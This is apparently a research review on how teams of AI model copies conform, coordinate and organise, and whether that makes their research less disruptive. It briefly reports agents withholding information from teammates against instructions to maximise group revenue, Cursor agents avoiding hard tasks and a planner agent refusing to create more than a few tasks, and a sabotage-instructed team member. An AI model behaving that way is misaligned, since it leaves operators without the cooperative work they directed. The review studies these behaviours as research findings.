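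Copies therefore seem to feel pressure to agree, and this pressure seems to increase with group size, but most of the increase may come with the first few colleagues. If so, a group of a thousand would not be much more conformist than a group of ten, though it would waste far more copies.

### What the effective team size leaves out

The entropy measure and the formula for effective team size can give very different answers. After self-correction on GSM-Hard, 42% of pairs agreed. Putting 0.42 into the formula gives a team of 30 an effective size of about 2.3, whereas entropy gives 6.1. After debate, the formula gives about 1.3 and entropy about 1.8. Debate reduces variety by both measures, but the drop is far larger by entropy.

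Entropy is higher because it counts every distinct wrong number as variety. Since most answers on GSM-Hard were wrong, much of the diversity that debate removed was variety among wrong answers. Bertalanič and Fortuna also measured whether copies tended to be right or wrong on the same problems, and by that measure every condition, including self-correction, had a hard ceiling.

High agreement can also occur without dependence. Two students who each get 90% of the questions right, and never speak, agree on at least 81% of them. The paper states that independent samples from a model have a correlation of zero by construction, but this is hard to reconcile with the 97% agreement it reports before any exchange on MMLU-Hard. Separate runs of a model are independent in that neither affects the other, but they share the model's knowledge and gaps, so thirty runs don't provide thirty independent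 pieces of evidence.

Bertalanič and Fortuna tried to correct for differences in question difficulty. After this correction, the remaining correlation on MMLU-Hard was 0.74 after debate, 0.33 after self-correction and 0.04 after noise. Debate therefore seems to make copies depend on one another even where raw agreement barely changes.

The results also come mostly from models with 7 to 32 billion weights, working without tools or assigned roles. The larger Qwen model lost even more variety in debate, with an effective team size of 1.24 on GSM-Hard. For a version of Qwen trained to reason at length, the effective size was only 1.02 in teams of five on MMLU-Hard. But that model was right 87% of the time by itself, so its copies would often agree simply because they were correct. A low effective team size is a problem only where the copies could usefully have answered differently, as they could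 when choosing what to investigate.

### When agreement is learning

Agents may agree after a discussion because the ones that were wrong have changed their minds. Bertalanič and Fortuna measured this in teams of ten. Wrong members adopted a correct majority's answer 79% of the time on GSM-Hard and 89% on MMLU-Hard, while right members adopted a wrong majority's answer 24% and 60% of the time. Copies were therefore more likely to be corrected than misled on both tests. The gap was much wider on GSM-Hard, which tests arithmetic, where a sound calculation is easier to recognise.

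These corrections add little to a vote, because a member that joins a majority doesn't change which answer wins. This helps explain how individual copies could learn from debate even though their teams did no better than teams that didn't debate.

For new research directions, how often correct members give in matters most, because a new idea usually starts with one member while the rest believe something else. At the MMLU-Hard rate, the only copy with the right answer has a 40% chance of keeping it through one round and, if nothing else changes, a 16% chance through two. A proposal for an unusual experiment may be even harder to defend than an answer to a physics question, since nobody can check it until someone runs the experiment.

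### One expert among several copies

A copy can also have information the others lack, even though they all have the same weights. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* by putting extra information in the context of one agent in a team of four. Some teams were four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku or of GPT-4o-mini, and others mixed the two models.

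In one task, the team imagined a crash on the Moon and ranked 15 items by their value for survival. The expert had NASA's reasons for ranking each item. After four rounds of discussion, the team's ranking had 79% more error than the expert's. The gap was about the same, 82%, when the team was told who the expert was. Earlier studies found that human teams usually match their expert once they know who it is.

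In one transcript, the expert explained that a portable heater was not very useful because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in temperature-controlled spacesuits. A teammate acknowledged the argument, then proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more did worse on this task and on another about choosing a student president, while teams that deferred to the expert did better. The pattern was similar on a third task, about survival at sea, but was not statistically significant.

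Pappu and colleagues also ran teams of two, four and eight, and the gap between team and expert widened with team size on all three tasks. The explanation for human teams predicts roughly this. A copy whose experiment has produced a strange result is temporarily the group's expert on it. If seven colleagues each ask for a small concession to the usual view, the final plan may keep little of the original idea.

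The tendency also helps protect a team from sabotage, since a group that waters down brilliant contributions will water down harmful ones too. When one member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team, the results hardly suffered. Pappu and colleagues suspect that training models to be agreeable is partly responsible for the tendency, but they did not compare models with and without that training.

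Pappu and colleagues' results on standard tests are less bleak than their abstract suggests. The abstract's losses of up to 41.1% are for teams that didn't know who their expert was, measured against an ideal observer who picks the best agent for every question. When they told teams of different models which member was strongest on each question, the teams beat the best single model on four of five tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the teams scored 36% and the best single model scored 29%. Agents can therefore use expertise in some settings, although a real laboratory rarely knows in advance which of its researchers is right.

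### Conformity in newer models

The study that compared five peers with ten found that every frontier model it tested conformed to some degree. The models moved readily towards an answer close to their own but hardly at all towards a distant one. The study concludes that a few agents suggesting small, plausible changes would sway a model more than a large group backing a very different answer.

This could hurt a new research direction in two ways. Other copies may barely move towards it, because it is far from what they already think. The copy that proposed it could also accept a standard dataset, then a familiar baseline, then the usual method, until it was running the experiment everyone else would have run. The study did not test research plans, so extending its result to them is a guess.

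Who the peers are may also matter. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) adapts Solomon Asch's 1951 experiment, in which people went along with a group's unanimous wrong answer about 32% of the time. In the AI version, a model answers a multiple-choice question after seeing seven other participants choose the same wrong option. The paper links conformity to who the peers appear to be, with models trusting their own kind, so a group of copies would be especially prone to conform.

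Models also differ greatly in how often they yield to their peers. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), 8% of Qwen3.5-4B agents yielded, compared with 25% for a Gemma model, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for a Llama model. The comparison is rough because the Llama agents had a different prompt format, but a laboratory worried about consensus pressure might benefit from testing several models before copying one.

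*Silent Dissent* also tested whether agents that had yielded still showed signs of their original premise in their internal activity. In Qwen3.6-27B the signal was 45% as strong as in agents whose peers had agreed with them, and in the Llama model only 6%. The paper reports these figures as an observation and not a finding, because each ratio compares different sets of test items and has no margin of error. Separately, merely mentioning a rival answer weakened the signal in both models about as much as yielding did.

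An easier way to keep a copy's first opinion is to save it before the copy sees any others. On GSM-Hard, the first answers of 30 copies have an effective team size of about 4.7 under Bertalanič and Fortuna's fitted law, more than twice the effective size after debate. On MMLU-Hard, saving the first answers would have preserved almost no diversity, because the copies already agreed before the debate.

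## Does coordination cost copies as much as it costs people?

Even when a group keeps considering an unusual idea, someone has to decide who will test it, wait for the result and combine that result with everyone else's work. The time and computation this takes, and the errors it introduces, are the group's coordination cost. This cost can rise with group size even if everyone agrees.

### Why the cost grows with the team

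Each member of a team of n people can talk to n − 1 others. Counting each pair once gives

n(n − 1)/2

possible links. A team of 5 has 10 links and a team of 50 has 1,225, so ten times as many people have more than 120 times as many links. This is an upper limit, because many pairs in a large team never need to talk.

In *The team scaling fallacy*, Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) measured how much labour coordination adds by having teams build a 188-piece LEGO set. Pairs of business students averaged 72 minutes of combined labour, and teams of four averaged 112, or 54% more. The larger teams finished in about 28 minutes and the pairs in about 36, so doubling the team cut the time by less than a quarter. Outsiders asked to predict the labour expected both team sizes to need about the same amount.

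Coordination accounts for only part of such losses. Staats and his co-authors list it separately from conflict between members and from lost motivation. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work* (1979), Latane, Williams and Harkins found that people clapped and shouted less hard in groups than alone, and that poor coordination did not fully explain the drop. In 1974, Ingham and three colleagues had separated reduced effort from poor coordination by having people pull a rope with accomplices who only pretended to pull. The participants still pulled less hard than they did alone, although they had almost nobody to coordinate with.

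Large teams don't always do worse than people working separately. In *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) gave 47 teams of one to 32 people an hour to find reports of typhoon damage in 1,567 tweets and map them. People in teams put in less effort than people working alone, but the largest teams still outperformed the same number of separate workers. Many tweets described the same damage, so it helped to see what others had already recorded.

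### How coordination could make research less disruptive

The burden of coordination can explain small-team disruption only if it affects a team's direction as well as its speed, since a team that spends half its time in meetings may still pursue a radical idea. It could affect direction by making plans hard to change. Walsh told The Conversation that small teams may be nimble enough to follow an unexpected finding, and the article compares large teams to shipping barges.

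Suppose a strange result turns up halfway through a project, and following it up would require every pair of team members to talk for an hour. In a team of four, each person would spend three hours talking. In a team of 40, each would spend 39 hours, about a working week, for a total of 1,560. A result worth following up in the small team could therefore take too much time in the large one. Large teams avoid most of these conversations by having managers, but a manager may know too little about the result to see why it matters.

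Walsh isn't sure whether small teams are more disruptive because they change course more often or because they start with more disruptive ideas. If they start with more disruptive ideas, the difficulty of coordinating explains much less.

### Which costs remain for copies

Copies mostly don't need recruiting or training, since a new copy starts with everything in the model's weights, but it lacks what the other copies have learned on the project. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *SquidAgent* that groups of agents working in parallel often run slower than a single agent. They attribute this to agents rediscovering things that the agent directing them already knows, such as earlier decisions, and to the work of reconciling outputs that don't fit together. Their own system ran 2.6 times as fast as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so better design can reduce these delays.

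Copies also don't get bored or tired, which removes the usual reasons for slacking. But they don't always help each other. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested groups of ten copies of one model on tasks that each required four pieces of information, mostly held by other copies. Sharing carried no penalty, and the instructions told every copy to maximise the group's revenue. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 79% as many tasks as a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted, while copies of OpenAI's o3 completed 17% as many. Copies of GPT-5-mini answered only 45% of requests for information.

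Yadav and colleagues conclude that several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing by it. The evidence is less clear for o3-mini, which answered 95% of requests in ordinary runs. Its score fell from 50% to 17% when the system sent out every possible request automatically, so it may have been unable to handle that many requests. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that had cooperated poorly. Every group had ten copies, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger groups cooperate less.

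Copies still have to divide the work, wait for steps that must come first, repair conflicting changes, and read one another's output. The total reading grows faster than the number of copies. If each of four copies writes a two-page report and reads all the others, the group reads 24 pages. Forty copies would read 3,120. A model reads quickly, but every page takes up room in a copy's context, and the operator pays for the computation.

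Splitting up the work can raise its cost and lower its quality. In one comparison in *When Parallelism Pays Off* (2026), a system that divided a coding project by file was 1.56 times as efficient but cost 60% more. On two sets of coding problems, a team of Claude Code agents finished first but wrote worse code than agents that did the steps in order.

### What serial work does to speed

Some of these costs would remain even if copies communicated perfectly. If one step needs the result of another, extra copies can only wait. Computer engineers calculate the effect with Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a fixed amount of work gets done when N processors share it:

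S(N) = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/N]

Here p is the share of the work that processors can do at the same time, and 1 − p is the share they must do in sequence.

If a project would take one copy 100 hours, and 10 of those hours are serial, ten copies can divide the other 90 and finish in 10 + 9 = 19 hours, which is 5.3 times as fast. A hundred copies need 10.9 hours and a thousand need 10.09. The project takes at least the 10 serial hours however many copies work on it, so the speed-up can't exceed ten. If half of the work is serial, the limit is two.

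Trammell's ceiling on parallel research depends partly on the same point. But Amdahl's law applies to a project of fixed size. A laboratory with a thousand copies could instead run a hundred projects with ten copies each, and finish each project in 19 hours. The law therefore limits how much a laboratory can speed up one line of research, but not how many lines it can pursue.

### Teams of copies as distributed systems

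Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, tested whether the law holds for AI agents. A distributed system is a set of separate computers that work together on a task, and they argue that a team of language models shares four properties with one:

- Independence: each agent has its own context and sees only part of the overall situation.
- Communication: agents coordinate by sending messages, because they have no shared memory to look into.
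- Concurrency: several agents work at the same time, so one may act on information that another has just made out of date.
- Fallibility: any agent can stall or make a mistake, and the mistake can spread.

In the experiment, teams of one to five copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2 worked on three programming projects. These were a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of simulated data and a program that draws an image. Each project had 20 parts and came in three versions. In the most parallel version, 18 parts were independent. In the mixed version, ten parts formed a chain and ten were independent. In the most serial version, 16 parts depended on each other. Under Amdahl's law, five copies could work at most about 3.6 times as fast as one copy on the most parallel version, 1.7 times as fast on the mixed version and 1.2 times as fast on the most serial version.

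In the first experiment, the experimenters assigned the parts in advance. More parallel projects sped up more, as the law predicts, and the most serial projects gained almost nothing from extra copies. Even on the most parallel projects, teams were slower than the law allows, mainly because of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

In the second experiment, the copies chose their own parts and negotiated with each other. The median speed-up was 0.88, compared with 1.36 for preassigned teams, so a typical self-organised team took longer than one copy working alone. Copies edited the same file at the same time, replaced a teammate's finished work, or started on a part before the parts it depended on existed. Self-organised teams failed a median of 19 software tests, compared with 4 for preassigned teams. Programmers often prevent such clashes with a lock, which lets only one agent change a file at a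 time, though Cursor's agents had trouble with locks.

Self-organised teams also exchanged more messages, and the number rose with team size. In some rounds, copies talked but completed nothing. One advantage of self-organising was that a copy could take over work from a slow teammate. The slowest copy in a round typically finished 2.6 seconds later than the average in preassigned teams and 1.4 seconds later in self-organised teams.

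Mieczkowski and colleagues measured resource use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. On the most serial projects, preassigned teams used 5.8 times as many tokens as a single copy but were only 1.13 times as fast. Larger self-organised teams used more tokens than smaller ones but were no faster.

On these projects, the copies knew from the start which parts depended on which. Researchers rarely know this, because the result of one experiment often determines which experiment makes sense next. Coordination would probably be harder in research, especially in a new field.

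In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had one to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as a shop and a library catalogue. Average token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents, which they treat as the most efficient team size. But total token use kept rising as teams grew, so a single agent used the fewest tokens overall. They didn't measure the quality of the applications in this test, so the results don't show whether adding an eighth agent improved the applications enough to justify the extra tokens.

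### Which tasks gained from more agents

The broadest comparison of this kind is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, using a single agent and four kinds of team. In independent teams, agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In decentralised teams, the agents debated, and in centralised teams, one agent directed the others. Hybrid teams had a director but also let the other agents message each other. Each team had the same total amount of computation as a single agent, so any computation it used for messages was unavailable for the task.

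The table shows the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change for the best and worst kinds of team.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
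| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis gained most because it divides easily. One agent could read the news, another could study a company's filings and a third could assess its operations, before the director combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent made a wall in three steps: it looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and crafted the wall. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, though only the crafting job was necessary. Using more agents lowered performance by an average of 0.3% across all tasks and kinds of team.

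A single agent took 7.2 turns of reasoning on average. Independent teams took 58% more, decentralised teams 263% more, centralised teams 285% more and hybrid teams 515% more. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to these averages:

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)<sup>1.724</sup>

where n is the number of agents. It rises faster than the number of agents but more slowly than the number of links, and predicts about 157 turns for a team of ten. This prediction is shaky, because it extends a curve based on teams of at most four. How a team was organised also made a large difference at the same size, since three independent agents took 11 turns and three debating agents took 26.

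Kim, Gu and their co-authors also say that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. But on the office tasks, debating teams did better than a single agent that already succeeded 63% of the time. The term for this effect in their statistical model also stops being significant when they account for having only six kinds of task.

Each trial in the experiment had an average of only 4,800 tokens for reasoning, a few pages of text, so even a short exchange of messages used up much of the budget. If copies worked on a research project for weeks, an exchange of the same length would use almost none of the budget. The independent teams' poor scores are also weak evidence about independent trajectories in research, because the program that joined the answers didn't compare them or pick the best, whereas a laboratory that ran ten separate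 projects would keep the successful ones.

### Would cheaper coordination make copies more disruptive?

Changing direction could be much easier for copies than for people. An operator can stop 40 copies, rewrite a page of their shared plan and restart them, without persuading anyone or finding a week for meetings. A copy restarted with a fresh context doesn't remember the month it spent on the old plan. Some copies might still build on outdated results, as in the programming teams, but checking 40 contexts for an old file is easier than retraining 40 people. If large human teams are less disruptive because they can't change course, this cause might hardly affect copies.

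The opposite argument is that laboratories will use easier coordination to build larger teams. Suppose each member of a project contributes 10 units of work, and every pair of members must maintain a link that takes 1 unit. The tenth member adds 10 units and nine links, for a net gain of 1 unit. An eleventh would produce no net gain, so the team stops growing at ten and uses 45 of its 100 units on coordination.

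If each link takes a tenth of the effort, the same reasoning produces a team of 100. It has 4,950 links at 0.1 units each, which take 495 of its 1,000 units of effort. Each member maintains 99 links instead of nine, and coordination still takes about half of the team's effort. If the effort of changing plans depends on this burden, changing plans is as hard for the large team of copies as for the small team of people. The high effort of coordinating may also have protected variety by forcing people to split into separate groups that couldn't follow each other's work closely.

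A laboratory could instead use the more efficient links to run ten separate teams of ten copies. Each team would use only 4.5 of its 100 units on coordination and could change direction without consulting the others. The teams would lose quick access to one another's results, which matters most when all the work has to fit into one product, such as a large piece of software. Early research on an uncertain question often doesn't have to fit together like that.

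The second argument seems stronger for a laboratory with a single goal and an obvious way to divide the work, because such a laboratory gains most from joining its copies together. The first argument is that copies could change direction easily, but this matters only if some copy is inclined to pursue a new direction. In Anthropic's experiment, copies without different starting points settled on similar ideas even though they had little to coordinate.

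None of these experiments measured how readily a group changes course. An experimenter could measure this by giving groups of four copies and groups of 40 the same surprising result halfway through a project, then recording how many copies follow it up and how much work the change takes.

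## Do flat groups of agents take more risks than hierarchical ones?

An operator can redirect forty copies in minutes, but somebody first has to choose the new direction. Every member of a flat group helps choose the work, while in a hierarchical group a few members choose it and the rest carry it out. Flat teams of scientists tend to do more disruptive research than hierarchical ones, but flat groups of copies might not take more risks. Cursor's coding agents avoided hard tasks when none of them was in charge.

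### Flat and tall teams of scientists

For *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, Fengli Xu, Lingfei Wu and James Evans used 89,575 statements in which the authors of a paper reported who did what. They looked at which activities the same people tended to report together. One cluster consisted of conceiving, designing, leading, supervising, coordinating, interpreting and writing, and they called the people who did these things lead authors. The others had supporting roles, such as collecting data or commenting on a draft. The L-ratio measures how widely a team shares its leadership:

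L = number of lead authors / number of authors

A team of eight has an L-ratio of 0.25 if two members are lead authors and 1 if everyone leads. Teams with a ratio below 0.5 count as tall, meaning hierarchical.

Most papers have no such statement, so Xu, Wu and Evans trained a model to estimate the roles and applied it to 16.4 million papers. The model's estimates correlated at 0.66 with the L-ratios that authors reported. Flatter teams combined more unusual topics and produced less developmental work. Their papers received fewer citations in the first ten years but more after twenty.

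Larger teams are usually taller, so these differences could have come from size. In *Quantifying Hierarchy in Scientific Teams*, Xu, Wu and Evans (2022) compared papers that the same scientist wrote in different teams. After controlling for team size, they found that the same person did more disruptive work when the team was flatter. The result also held after controls for field, career age and funding. They suggest that giving a supporting author a leading role may increase novelty more than changing the number of authors.

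They also say the causes remain unclear. A scientist might share the leadership of a project when the question is open, and take sole charge when the plan is settled and the remaining work is mostly data collection. The kind of project would then determine both the team's structure and its result.

### Hierarchy without size, and a narrower definition of leadership

*Not Just Large* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows how much hierarchy can vary among teams of similar size. In a sample of 150,817 papers from the 15 countries that publish most, tall teams wrote 45.0% of the papers from China, 39.7% of those from South Korea and 36.2% of those from Japan, compared with 19.9% of those from the United States. East Asian teams are also larger, but size explained little of the difference. Their average L-ratio was 0.197 lower than that of teams elsewhere, and 0.166 lower after controlling for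 team size. The study did not test whether the taller teams were less disruptive.

The L-ratio seems to depend heavily on how researchers process the statements. Both studies took most of their statements from PLOS journals and treated the same seven activities as leadership. Yet Xu, Wu and Evans reported an average L-ratio of 0.43 for *PLOS ONE*, while Liu and colleagues found that half the papers from outside East Asia had an L-ratio above 0.75.

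Liu and colleagues point out that a narrower definition of leadership reverses the result. In *Do more heads imply better performance?* (2026), Zhao, Wang and colleagues counted only "thought leaders", the authors who conceived and designed the experiments. In more than 140,000 PLOS papers, teams with more of them tended to produce less disruptive work.

Both results could be right. Suppose one member of a team of five has an odd idea for an experiment, and all five help to interpret the results and write the paper. The team has an L-ratio of 1 but only one thought leader. If all five had designed the experiment together, they might have settled on something more conventional. If this explanation is right, a group of copies could have a single planner and still do disruptive research, as long as the other copies helped to interpret the results. But this is a guess, because neither study observed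 how the teams worked.

### How an orchestrator-worker design works

Many groups of AI agents have a steeper hierarchy than almost any human team. In an orchestrator-worker design, one agent plans and assigns tasks, and the others carry them out and report back. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a system of this kind, which answers questions by searching the web and a user's documents. It works as follows:

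1. A user asks a question. The lead agent makes a plan and saves it, because the system cuts off the lead agent's context if it grows beyond 200,000 tokens.
2. The lead agent starts several subagents, typically three to five. It gives each one an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task.
3. The subagents search at the same time, each in its own context. Each one evaluates what it finds and adjusts its next search.
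4. Each subagent sends its findings to the lead agent in condensed form. The lead agent then decides whether to start more subagents or change the plan.
5. When the lead agent has enough material, another agent adds the citations, and the user receives the report.

If only the lead agent counts as a leader, the L-ratio is 0.2 with four subagents and 0.01 with 99, so this design becomes more hierarchical with each subagent the operator adds.

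A university laboratory has a similar structure, led by a principal investigator who wins the grants and divides up the work, but its members usually have more freedom. A doctoral student often has some say in the choice of project, whereas in Anthropic's system the user sets the question and the lead agent alone divides it into tasks.

Lab members also hear about each other's projects at meetings and over lunch, but subagents see only their own tasks, and the lead agent sees only what they report. If a subagent leaves out a strange detail because it seems irrelevant to the task, no other agent will learn of it.

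The two arrangements differ most in what a worker can pursue without being asked. A student can spend a few evenings on a side project and then surprise the principal investigator with the result. A subagent can follow an unexpected lead within its own task, but it can't discuss the lead with other subagents, and the lead agent can't redirect it while it is working.

Anthropic limited the tasks because short instructions led subagents to duplicate work. For example, when the lead agent told them to research the semiconductor shortage, one looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others both investigated current supply chains. Tighter instructions prevent this duplication, but they also make a worker less likely to come across something nobody was looking for.

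On Anthropic's internal test, a system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone. One of the tasks was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 stock index. This task divides easily into parts and has a definite answer, so success on it is weak evidence about research that requires coming up with a new question. Extra computation may also explain much of the gain, since Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many.

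### Cursor's equal agents

In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Wilson Lin describes how Cursor tried to get many agents to build large programs together. The main project was a web browser written from scratch. Lin expected a plan made in advance to be too rigid, so in the first design the agents had equal status and no leader. They shared a file that listed who was doing what. Each agent read the file, claimed a task and updated its entry. A lock on the file was supposed to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

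Some agents held the lock for too long, some forgot to release it, and others changed the file without it. Twenty agents slowed to the pace of two or three, because they spent most of their time waiting.

Cursor then removed the lock. Any agent could read the file freely, and the system rejected an agent's change only if another agent had altered the file since the first one read it. This was simpler and more reliable, but Lin writes that the agents "became risk-averse". They made small, safe changes, none took responsibility for a hard problem, and work went on for long periods without progress. In a later account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin explains that the agents were avoiding conflict with each other's work. A small change in one corner of a program is less likely to conflict with another agent's change than a redesign of the program's core.

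The third design gave agents separate roles. Planners explored the code and created tasks, and could start sub-planners for particular areas. Workers each took a task and finished it without talking to other workers or thinking about the whole program. At the end of each cycle, a judge decided whether the work should continue. This solved most of the coordination problems. Hundreds of agents ran for nearly a week and wrote more than a million lines of code.

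The browser worked, though not perfectly. Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, reports that the project's automated checks were failing at first and that it had no build instructions. After Cursor added them, he built the browser and opened two websites. Both were legible and looked mostly correct, with faults such as a huge plus icon on Google's home page.

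Adding a leader didn't always help. In one version of Cursor's system, a single agent planned, assigned tasks, reviewed code and merged the results. It stopped at random, did the workers' jobs itself and refused to create more than a few narrow tasks. In the final version, the planner wrote no code, and each worker returned its finished task with a note on its findings and concerns. Cursor also removed the judge. It removed another agent, which checked all the work before it went into the shared program, because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. Lin concludes that the right amount of structure is "somewhere in the middle".

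This is a company's account of building software, not a controlled experiment. Cursor changed the models and instructions as well as how the agents were organized, and Lin writes that the instructions mattered more than the models or the software that ran them. He doesn't report how many hard tasks the agents attempted under each design.

Some of the caution clearly had other causes. The agents produced only a few tasks when told to generate "many tasks", but became much more ambitious when told to generate 20 to 100. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that agents in later trials had learned not to touch the core code from working on existing programs under human supervision. Cursor responded by letting them break things on purpose. In both cases, the agents could become bolder without changing who was in charge.

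### A self-organising group that had to be bold

*AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026) tested a group of agents with no central planner on research problems. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The standard group had three analysts to propose experiments and six experiment agents to run them.

The agents began by discussing possible research directions on a shared forum. Once a majority had voted to stop, one of the analysts wrote down which agents would work on which direction. This analyst had no special authority, since the job went to the last participating analyst in alphabetical order. Every agent could see every result, including the failures. If a team went, for example, ten experiments without progress, the agents reopened the discussion and could form new teams.

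The agents claimed experiments from a shared queue, which rejected out-of-date changes much as Cursor's second design did. But Gao and colleagues also required any analyst who proposed two experiments to make at least one of them bold, or to explain in public why no bold option existed. An experiment counted as bold if it changed the size of a model by at least 10%, tested a direction raised in earlier discussions that nobody had tried, or was designed to confirm or refute the team's current hypothesis. The bar was fairly low, but it kept analysts from leaving all the risk to others.

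The group did well against Autoresearch, a single agent that used the same model and ran the same number of experiments. When training a small language model, the group needed 34 experiments to reach an error level that Autoresearch reached after 65. When both then started from the group's improved program, the group found seven further improvements in 93 experiments, and Autoresearch found none in 100. Autoresearch never proposed the first of these, a change in the order of two steps inside the network. On 24 biomedical tasks, the group beat an average of 74.4% of human entries, and Autoresearch beat 66.1%. Both averages have standard errors of six or seven percentage points, so this difference is less certain.

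A comparison between versions of the group is more relevant to hierarchy. The best error on the language model task, where lower is better, was 0.9833 with teams that the experimenters fixed in advance and 0.9806 with teams that the agents chose at the start and could not change. It was 0.9794 with the full group's own starting teams but no later reorganisation, and 0.9777 with the full group.

This is reasonable evidence that agents benefit from choosing their own teams, but weaker evidence that reorganising them later helps. Each figure comes from one run, and Gao and colleagues estimate that results vary between repeated runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0007. The difference between two runs therefore has a standard deviation of about 0.0010, so the last gap, 0.0017, could be due to chance.

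None of these versions had a planner in charge, so the experiment doesn't compare a flat group with a hierarchical one. Whether the group was flat at all depends on who counts as a leader. Its L-ratio is 0.33 if only the analysts count, which would make it a tall team, and 1 if every agent that proposed a direction counts. The agents also worked towards a fixed score, so they could choose a new method but not a new question.

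### A direct test of flat and hierarchical teams

Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2025) compared the two structures directly in *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* Their flat teams had three, five or seven agents. Each agent answered a question alone, then revised its answer after seeing the others', and the team decided by majority vote. The hierarchical teams had either a leader and three subordinates, or a leader, two managers and four subordinates. The leader told the others how to approach the question and then chose the team's answer, even if most of the others disagreed.

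The teams used four small open models and answered questions about common sense, strategy, social situations and implicit hate speech. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for flat teams, then for hierarchical teams.

| Task | Qwen | LLaMA | Mistral | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense | 85 / 75 | 79 / 69 | 71 / 64 | 66 / 50 |
| Strategy | 61 / 52 | 67 / 51 | 63 / 57 | 61 / 55 |
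| Social situations | 68 / 54 | 54 / 44 | 52 / 45 | 49 / 42 |
| Hate speech | 49 / 42 | 44 / 39 | 36 / 41 | 38 / 32 |

Flat teams did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The size of their advantage is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The table gives an average gap of about 8 points, while the text gives 5.26. In the separate tests for each task, flat teams were significantly better only on common sense and strategy, and slightly worse on hate speech.

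The test also measured accuracy rather than risk. A majority vote can correct one agent's mistake, but a leader that makes the same mistake can overrule everyone else. Muralidharan and colleagues acknowledge that hierarchy may work better on complex tasks with clear parts, a description that fits building a browser.

### What leaders do to research ideas

Two other studies tested tasks closer to choosing a research question. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of agents discussed ideas on 20 machine learning topics, some with a leader and some without. The experimenters measured how similar each later contribution was to the leader's opening or, in groups without a leader, to the first speaker's. The average similarity was 0.63 with a leader and about 0.44 without one, where 1 means the same content. The agents under a leader also said much less in total. So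 a leader seems to keep the discussion close to its own opening, even when nobody forbids other ideas.

*Beyond Brainstorming* (2025) is more favourable to leaders, reporting that adding one to a group of three agents clearly improved the ratings of the group's research proposals. Evaluators scored the proposals for novelty, workability, relevance and specificity. The paper suggests that the leader helped the group reconcile conflicting ideas into a more ambitious plan.

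These findings are compatible, because a discussion that stays close to one idea can turn it into a better proposal. An operator might therefore appoint a leader to get a single good plan, but might do better without one when looking for ten different directions. A flat structure doesn't guarantee variety, though. Anthropic's nine Claude copies had no leader but still settled on similar ideas when they lacked different starting points.

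### Hard tasks without an owner and ideas without a hearing

Cursor's agents and the human teams faced different kinds of risk. Cursor had already decided to build a browser, and everyone knew which parts would be difficult. The risk was that an agent would take on one of those parts and fail, or get in another agent's way. Disruptive research often starts from a question nobody had planned to study. A hierarchical team can be very good at difficult work on an old question, as large physics projects show.

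Suppose a project has one hard task, and each of ten equal copies has a 5% chance of volunteering for it. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.40

A planner can simply assign the task. Now suppose that each copy has a 10% chance of thinking of a promising new question. If every copy may pursue its own question, the chance that the group pursues at least one is

1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.65

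If the copies need a planner's approval, and the planner accepts only one promising question in five, the chance is

1 − 0.98<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.18

The same planner makes the group more likely to do the hard task and less likely to try a new question. These figures are for copies that decide independently, and copies with the same weights may not.

In human teams, junior members may also keep ideas to themselves to protect their careers. Copies have no such reason, but a planner still controls which tasks they get and what text they see. Workers in Cursor's final design could mention an odd finding in the note they sent back, but the planner decided whether anyone followed it up.

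### An experiment that could separate the two

An experimenter could compare three arrangements of copies of one model: a flat group, a flat group in which each hard task has a named owner, and a group with a planner. Half the groups would work on a fixed project whose tasks the experimenter had already rated for difficulty. The other half would receive only a field and choose their own questions. All groups would have the same computing budget and the same instructions about how ambitious to be. Each copy would privately write what it would most like to investigate, once before it saw any plan or message and once afterwards.

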